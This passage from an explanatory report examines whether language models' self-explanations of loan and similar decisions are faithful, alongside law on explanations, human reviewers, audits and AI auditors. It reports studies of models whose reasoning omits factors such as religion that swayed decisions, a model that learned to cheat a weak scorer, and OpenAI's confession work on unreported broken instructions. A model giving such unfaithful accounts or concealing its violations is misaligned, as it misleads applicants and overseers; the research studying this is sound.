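How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%, but a reminder of the model's own earlier answer in only 35.5%. A loan application is more likely to contain social pressure, such as "your adviser told me this would be approved", than a stolen answer key.

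Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is normally all an applicant would receive. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A lender that uses such a model should keep the reasoning text, because it may contain a reason missing from the letter.

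### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced AI decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions but went unmentioned in the AI's reasoning. One AI model suggested facts that might influence a decision. For each fact, a model then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that fact. If the fact shifted the tested model's decisions by more than chance would explain, the researchers checked how often that model's reasoning had cited it as a consideration. They reported facts that the model cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

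One study tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, which amounts to about 90 extra approvals. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

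A regulator might not think to test for some of the factors. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Such a remark shows that the model registered the fact, but not that the fact had no effect.

The average effects are small, and the rewritten applications may have differed in other ways. But a refusal letter based on the reasoning in the religion example would give a respectable reason and state the debt ratio correctly. An applicant who read it would have no cause to suspect that religion had made the difference.

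### The evidence that self-explanations are informative

The strongest positive evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Someone who knows why the lender refused one applicant should be better at guessing whether a neighbour will get a loan. Their test has five steps:

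1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in no more than two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
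5. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers count which predictions were right.

Accuracy can rise only a little if it was already high, so they divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 80 with them. The explanations remove 10 of its 30 mistakes, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. A rise in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90 also gives 0.33, because it removes the same share of the mistakes.

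Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on three diseases, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. On average, every model's explanations helped the five predictors. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. By dataset, the gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

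No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. But a predictor that knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, in every case would have scored 78%, while that model's explanations scored 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from 100%.

A good explanation might help only because it contains sensible thoughts about the question. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, for instance Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The model's own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. That suggests some self-knowledge, meaning information about the model that an outsider cannot get from its answer alone. Some of the advantage may come from the model's chain of thought,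 which the outside model did not see. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write a chain of thought first.

The models have some self-knowledge, but not much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from outside models, and the other families show a similar pattern. An outside model that was given only the question and the answer could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Self-explanations seem to help prediction mostly because they are good guesses about why anyone would give that answer.

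Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle GPT-5.2 gave sounds neutral, and nobody could have found the problem from the explanation alone.

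However, concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled the predictors more often when the similar case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

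An explanation that predicts well must contain some information about how the model behaves, but it may still leave out a reason. If the lender's original formula came with the explanation "your income is too low for someone with two open loans", a reader would correctly predict a refusal for a neighbour who earns 3,100 euros and has the same loans and the same 2 years at the address. The reader would also be right after most other small changes. The prediction would fail only for someone with 11 years at the same address, because the explanation omits the address rule, which a newcomer would want to challenge. The gain in prediction is also an average over thousands of cases, whereas a refused applicant needs their own explanation to be right.

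### Asking the model what would change its decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a counterfactual as an example of an explanation that might satisfy the GDPR, so a lender might ask its language model for one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could provide one. They used tables with only two to four features, so they could run each model on every possible combination of values and find the smallest change that actually altered its answer.

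When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes too small to alter the answer. On the income questions, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tests, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time, even when asked for it.

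For a borrower, the first kind of answer might be "we would have approved you at 20,000 euros a month", which is true but useless. The second might be "we would have approved you at 3,200 euros a month". If the language model behaved like the lender's formula, an applicant who found a job at that salary would score −1.6 and be refused again.

Larger models may be better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models of different sizes and found that each doubling in size raised the share of changes that worked by about 12 percentage points. The 2025 study found no clear link with a model's general ability, but it used different tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues used film reviews and pairs of sentences, and changing a few emotional words is often enough to turn a bad review into a good one. With tables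 of numbers, the model has to identify its own threshold.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried telling the models to identify the key evidence before changing the text. The changes then more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they altered the models' answers less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A lender that chose its prompt by asking staff which explanations sounded best could therefore end up with less faithful ones.

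As with any counterfactual, the lender should run the altered application before passing on the suggestion.

### Can training make the reports more faithful?

The wording a model is given can change what it reports about itself. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and required them to rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool was described as resetting the model's internal state, but it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. These ratings concern a supposed internal state, not the reasons for a decision, so the result bears only indirectly on refusal letters. But it gives a lender reason to be careful with questions such as "how confident were you in this refusal?"

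Training can improve a model's self-explanations, at least for the kinds of influence that the training covers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The training rewarded the model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

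The researchers measured the correlation between the words that mattered and the words the explanation mentioned, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if there is no connection. Training raised it from near zero to as much as 0.66 in two small models, and it reached 0.69 on types of question that the training had not included. But a model trained on the influence of random words improved much less, or not at all, when the influence was a user's stated opinion, and the same was true of a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. A lender that trained its model to disclose the effect of a postcode therefore couldn't be sure that the model would also disclose the effect of a surname.

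In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became good at this, yet their explanations still rarely mentioned those insertions. So a model can contain usable information about what influences it without including it in its explanations.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to deal with this by separating the honest report from the answer. Ordinary training rewards an answer for several things, such as being correct, helpful and agreeable, and a model can sometimes get a higher reward by hiding a shortcut than by disclosing it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, which the model writes after its main answer. A separate scoring system rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the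 main answer, so disclosing a fault does not lower the model's reward in training.

The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful points. In one test, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts were wrong. Its confession reported that the letter had not met the length requirement.

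OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried to provoke misbehaviour in a range of tests. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. In a separate experiment, the model learned to cheat a weak scoring system, but it eventually confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had not complied.

The two figures measure different things. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The confession rate is a share only of the cases in which it broke an instruction. Two invented sets of 100 tasks show how far they can diverge:

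| | Instructions broken | Confessed | Not confessed | Unconfessed share of all tasks | Confession rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that often misbehaves | 40 | 36 | 4 | 4% | 90% |
| Model that rarely misbehaves | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4% | 20% |

So a figure of 4.4% doesn't mean the model confesses 95.6% of its violations. A buyer of such a system should ask for both numbers.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. Its experiments used relatively little computation and data, and it does not yet know whether confessions stay honest when it scales up the training. It also reports that nearly all of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction. That is encouraging about deliberate deception but less so about refusal letters, because if religion tipped a loan decision and the model's reasoning contained nothing about religion, a confession might miss it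 without any intent to deceive. Confessions also report broken instructions, so they would help most if the lender had told the model exactly which facts it may not use.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a separately trained "honest persona" to review the answers of a model trained to hide its misbehaviour. The persona's verdicts were right 96% of the time.

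### Could a deployer send a self-explanation to the applicant?

None of the laws covered so far prohibits a deployer from using a language model to write its statement of reasons, but the statement must be accurate. The GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure the controller actually applied, and American credit law requires the factors the lender actually considered. A model's explanation of its own decision may meet either standard, but a lender that forwards one unchecked has no good basis for believing it does, because the evidence so far does not support a general assumption that such explanations are true.

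The lender can treat the model's self-explanation as a draft and test it. Suppose the draft gives low income and a recent change of job as the reasons, and the model refuses the application in 18 of 20 runs. If the lender raises the income in the application, the model refuses in 4 of 20 runs, so income belongs in the letter. If the lender instead deletes the change of job, the model still refuses in 18 of 20, so the lender should remove that reason.

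This kind of test can detect unsound explanations, but incomplete ones are much harder to rule out. The lender would have to guess what the draft has omitted, and a free-text application contains too many possible factors to check them all, from the applicant's surname to the formality of the language. The method of Arcuschin and colleagues automates some of the guessing, but it finds only factors that a person or a model has suggested, and it measures their average effect over many applications. Neither legal standard requires a complete account, but a letter that omitted the deciding fact would be unlikely to meet either. Sending an untested draft is therefore risky, but sending a tested one is defensible if the lender has also checked for the most likely omissions.

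Omissions remain a problem even when fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an application for public housing in the United States from a family whose assets were too high and who also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model that had both the rules and the application mentioned only the assets in its explanation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

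Arunkumar collected 141,750 such explanations from 20 models, for seven sets of rules that included food assistance and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more separate reasons, correcting only one almost never led to approval. The strongest commercial models cited enough facts to make approval possible in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but smaller models did much worse. Asking the models for every rule that caused the refusal helped. In a more reliable design, the software that applies the rules would list each one the applicant failed, and the language model would only put that list into plain words.

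## Can human reviewers, auditors and courts supply the missing transparency?

If a lender can't rely on the explanation its model generates for a refusal, it can have a person check the decision. A staff reviewer sees one application at a time, usually with the score already on the screen. An independent auditor mostly sees statistics about thousands of applications. If the applicant complains, a regulator or judge sees whatever records the companies involved have kept.

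### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Both duties have been postponed to December 2027 for Annex III systems.

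The GDPR and the AI Act treat human involvement differently. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a person had a meaningful part in it, which European regulators take to mean that the person had the authority and competence to change the result. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 as requiring a person inside each decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring effective supervision. The supervisor might watch the whole system and step in only when something looks wrong, which may protect people better than having someone sign off on every decision.

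A weak human reviewer can leave a refused loan applicant worse off than no reviewer at all. If a loan officer opens each file and almost always agrees with the score, the lender will argue that a person made the decision. The applicant may then lose the GDPR's right to an explanation without getting a real second opinion.

Ben Green raised a similar concern about government in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to the official who signs off each result. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it.

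### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

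One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed LIME-based explanations of how each characteristic affected the grade, so a professional might see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female".

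The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as often as the fair one, despite a clearer warning than most real reviewers get. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also shifted choices against Italians.

The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. When it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. The sums at stake were small, so a bank's staff might behave differently with real loans. Still, giving these reviewers the explanation that a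 discrimination lawyer would most want did not stop the discrimination.

Other experiments had similar results. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen on decisions about defendants awaiting trial. A risk score did not make participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions.

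### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight. If a model judges 75 of 100 applications correctly, a reviewer who always agrees with it also gets 75 right but catches none of its mistakes. Researchers therefore measure separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also got a written explanation, and some saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Both additions made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The explanations still raised accuracy, because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. People took agreement between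 the two assessments as proof that the AI was right, although it was no more accurate in those cases, and disagreement didn't change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported a much better result on a different task, answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The results imply that the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly.

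| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people trust right answers and reject wrong ones, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The results probably differ from those for car prices because a reader can check an LSAT argument step by step but has less to check in an explanation of a car's price.

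In *Show me the evidence* (2026), fact-checkers relied on wrong advice no more when explanations pointed to specific evidence than when they had no explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. An explanation written by a language model increased their trust and was associated with poorer error detection, while a tool that only helped them find relevant information reduced their reliance on the AI, sometimes too much. A loan officer can check a stated income against a payslip, but nothing in the file shows whether two years at an address makes someone a worse risk. An explanation that cites the address can therefore persuade the officer but can't help them check that reasoning.

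In an experiment on reporting illegal online content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that errors that looked nearly right reduced people's accuracy most, and plainly irrelevant ones least. A better system may make its overseers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors 40 clinicians made when diagnosing knee injuries from scans with AI assistance.

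Court staff did better on a task that came with a checklist. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewer must check that the claimant met each legal requirement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they matched or outperformed it on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. So Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms fits predictions about people's future behaviour rather well, but it is too broad to hold for tasks like this one.

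Deployers can make human review more likely to work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, requiring reasons whether they agree or disagree, giving them enough time for each case, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) also asks whether more than one person oversees each case. If the invented lender's officer had to judge the application before seeing the score of −1.8, the file would contain a human reason that the score could not have influenced. But the officer would need much longer per application, and lenders often buy such software to save that time.

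### What an auditor can learn from the outside

How much an auditor learns depends on what the lender lets them see.

An auditor who has only the outputs can compare results between groups. Suppose 800 long-settled applicants and 200 newcomers apply to the invented lender, which approves 400 (50%) of the long-settled applicants and 60 (30%) of the newcomers. The auditor can see the gap but not its cause, because the newcomers may also have lower incomes.

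The auditor would learn from the lender's documents that the model uses the number of years an applicant has lived at an address. The documents would also show who chose that feature and what tests the developers ran, but only by the lender's own account, and the model in use may no longer match that account.

An auditor who can run the model can check the lender's account of how it decides. They could change the time at the address to 11 years for each of the 140 refused newcomers, leave everything else the same and count the approvals. If 50 now pass, the address rule decided those 50 cases. Reading the weights would be quicker for a four-number formula, but running altered applications is more useful for a language model. The lender can allow such tests under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything.

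Auditors often have less to work with. At a 2025 roundtable reported in WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), the auditor Gemma Galdón-Clavell described recruiters who use other companies' systems but have little control over them and can see little of how they work. She added that current rules don't give auditors the power to assess every feature that might stand in for a protected characteristic.

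### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit uses the tool's outputs to calculate how often candidates of each sex and racial group advance, then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using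 the tool.

A good ratio can also be misleading when data is missing. Suppose another 50 candidates in that example didn't state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, 50 of 150 women would have advanced, and their ratio would be only 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for this kind of missing data, they found that many audited tools could break the four-fifths rule.

For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 10 of 200 candidates, all 10 could be men even though equal numbers of men and women scored above the median and the audit showed a perfect ratio of 1.

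Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their software falls under it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the researchers call null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the older audit was no longer available there. As far as the researchers knew, the city had no central collection of audits, and they recommended creating one with a standard format.

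The city's enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls about the law went to the wrong place. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found 17 potential violations among the same 32, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

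The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. In a separate follow-up audit, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

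Even a perfect audit under this law would not tell rejected candidates why they failed, but it could give them a reason to be suspicious, which a rejection alone does not. If a woman can find the audit and learns that the tool advances women at 60% of the rate for men, she has grounds to ask for more information.

### What an official must know about a tool

Courts can obtain material that applicants and most auditors can't. A judge can order disclosure, examine trade secrets in private, appoint an expert and rule against an organisation that fails to account for its decision. Deciding what to do with the material is harder than obtaining it when nobody can interpret the model.

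In Britain, judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether it decided lawfully, not whether the result was right. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considers this procedure poorly suited to automated decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer. Public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and the Commission says it is unclear whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to carry out some of its functions.

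In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) looks at decisions in which an AI system makes a recommendation and an official has the final say. The UK's Article 22C doesn't cover such decisions if the official's involvement is meaningful, so Huq turns to a duty named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know to decide properly. For AI, this means an official has to know enough about a tool to judge how far to rely on it.

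This approach doesn't require anyone to explain the model. A judge can ask what the official knew about the tool's error rate, whether anyone had tested the tool on people like the claimant, and what information it left out. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were. An official who knew only that the supplier recommended the tool would have a weak defence.

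The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2020, though under equality law. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The court accepted that the manufacturer might want secrecy but held that the police still had a duty to check.

The Tameside duty has limits. Courts let the authority decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if its choice was irrational, so a short briefing on the tool may be enough. A successful claimant usually gets a new decision, which may still go against them. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone turned down by a private bank.

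Claimants need to know that a tool played a part in a decision before they can argue about it. Public authorities have a duty of candour in these cases, which requires them to set out the relevant facts, but they can disclose only the information they have. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) predicts several changes for public lawyers within a year, including an "AI duty of candour".

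### Reconstructing a decision made by several companies

The organisation that owes an explanation often lacks the evidence for it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, November 2026) traces this problem to the way companies build AI services. One decision may pass through models, data sources, software and business rules that belong to different organisations.

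Suppose the invented lender buys a loan-assessment service. The service adds data from a credit agency and a copy of the lending policy to each application, and sends it all to a language model that another company hosts. The model returns a risk rating, the service converts it into a score, and the lender compares that score with its threshold. The lender refuses an applicant in March, and the applicant complains in September. The lender must explain the refusal, but it may have only the application it sent and the score it got back.

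Jankov and Piernot say that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds or later processing behind a particular result. To reconstruct the March refusal, the companies would need to have kept at least the following records.

| Record | Who is likely to hold it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The application and the credit agency's data, exactly as the model received them | Lender, agency and service | Shows whether a fact was wrong |
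| The full instructions and every document added to them | Service | Shows which policy the model was told to apply |
| The model's version and settings, including any random choices | Model's host and service | Shows whether a new run tests the same system |
| The model's original answer, with any reasoning text | Service or model's host | May contain a reason missing from the letter |
| The conversion into a score, and the threshold on that day | Service and lender | Separates the model's output from choices people made |
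| What the loan officer saw, when they saw it and what they changed | Lender | Shows whether a person really took part |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise treats audit trails as one way to verify human oversight. The AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must retain the logs they control for at least six months. These logs are mainly for detecting risks and monitoring the system, so they need not contain everything in the table. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

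Six months is short for a legal dispute. CK, the Austrian who was denied a phone contract, won her first court ruling in 2019 and was still fighting for an explanation more than five years later. A lender would do better to keep the records for as long as an applicant can sue, and to strictly limit who may read them. The records contain personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow the lender to keep indefinitely.

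Courts face the same problem with the AI tools that judges use. The dissertation *Enabling contestation* argues that judiciaries should take measures during the development of these tools so that litigants can later challenge their output.

Even complete logs would only show what happened. To find out whether an applicant's income or surname changed a loan decision, someone has to change that detail in the application and run the same model again. This is impossible if the company hosting the model has replaced it without keeping a copy, so the lender's contract should require the host to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can complain.

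## Can another AI system check and explain the first one?

Changing one detail in an application and running the model again is tedious, and a thorough check may take thousands of runs. A second AI system could do this overnight. Researchers suggested using AI to oversee AI years before any system was capable of it.

### Two early proposals

*Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) describes a hypothetical lawsuit against a bank whose program turned down black applicants more often than white ones. The bank had asked for software that used neither race nor any substitute for it, such as a postcode. But the applicants showed that the program had refused black people whose credit scores were at least as good as those of white people it had approved. The court had to work out whether the programmers had used race deliberately or the program had found a substitute in the data by itself.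 An expert witness couldn't help, because nobody can read such a program and it keeps no record of its steps.

The Etzionis, a sociologist and a computer scientist, proposed separate oversight programs called AI Guardians, which would query, audit and monitor the programs that make decisions. If a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan, a Guardian would check whether it had used illegally obtained medical records or had inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements.

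The Etzionis assumed that a Guardian could discover what the programmers had intended as well as what the program did, which seems too optimistic. Two banks could end up with identical models, one by instruction and the other by accident, and examining the models wouldn't reveal which was which, though the programmers' emails might. They also thought a Guardian would respect privacy and trade secrets better than a human inspector because it has no interests of its own, but the company that sells it to the bank does. Their prediction that a Guardian would need only a tiny fraction of a human's time has proved more accurate.

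In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues made the more modest proposal that the law treat the system that explains a decision as separate from the system that makes it. The explanation system would only have to vary the inputs and report whether the outcome changed, so a lender could keep its model secret. The proposal assumes that someone can translate the inputs into terms people understand, which is easy for income and hard for the pixels of a photograph. It also works best if the designers know in advance which terms a court will ask about. If nobody had planned for questions about religion, the explanation system might need new data to answer one.

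### What questioning finds and misses

Suppose an AI auditor can submit applications to the invented lender but sees only approvals and refusals, not the formula. It starts with the refused applicant and changes one feature at a time.

| Change | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the income in steps of 100 euros | Approval from 4,800 euros | Income matters |
| Add years at the address, one by one | Approval from 11 years | Time at the address matters |
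| Remove one loan, then both | Refusal each time | Loans don't matter |

The conclusion about loans is false. Removing the loans raises the score, but not enough for this applicant to pass, so the auditor does not detect the improvement.

The auditor can correct this mistake by testing other applicants. It could invent 20 people with two loans each, covering every combination of five incomes (2,000 to 6,000 euros in steps of 1,000) and four lengths of residence (0, 5, 10 and 15 years). The lender approves 10 of them. When the auditor removes the loans and changes nothing else, the lender approves 17. The average effect is

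$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[d(x_i')-d(x_i)\bigr]=\frac{17-10}{20}=0.35$$

where *d* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, *xᵢ* is an applicant with two loans and *xᵢ′* is the same applicant without them. Clearing the loans would therefore rescue 35% of these applicants. The figure depends on whom the auditor invents, however. Among people who earn 6,000 euros or more, the effect would be zero, because the lender approves all of them anyway.

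A language model needs far more runs because its answers vary and the effects may be small. In the loan experiment described earlier, belonging to a minority religion raised one model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Suppose a model approves about half of all applications, and an auditor compares two separate groups of *n* applications each. The groups' approval rates will typically differ by chance by about √(0.5/*n*), which is 7 points for 100 applications and 1.4 points for 2,500. A person who checked 100 files in each group could hardly distinguish a 3.7-point effect from chance. An AI auditor can check thousands, and it can reduce the noise further by submitting two versions of the same application.

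Even a large audit can miss a rule that rarely applies. Suppose a system wrongly refuses one file in 10,000 because of an odd combination of facts, such as a particular employer and a recent move. An audit of 5,000 randomly chosen files has a 61% chance of containing no such case. Even if it contains one, a single strange refusal among thousands of files is easy to overlook. An auditor that looks for suspicious combinations can do better than random sampling, but it has to guess which combinations to look for.

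Questioning a model also doesn't show what it infers from a fact. If changing a surname changes the decision, the model may have treated the name as a sign of religion, nationality or social class. The effect alone may be enough for a discrimination claim, but explaining the decision requires looking inside the model.

### Tracing an answer through the model

While a neural network processes a text, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Anthropic (2025) published a method for turning these numbers into an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one answer. It works roughly as follows:

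1. Researchers train a replacement network to imitate the model's internal calculations. Its building blocks are meant to correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5", and only a few are active at a time.
2. They give the model a prompt and record which building blocks are active. Wherever the replacement differs from the original on that prompt, they add a correction.
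3. They calculate how much each active block contributed to later ones and to the answer, and remove the weak links.
4. They suppress or swap a block in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

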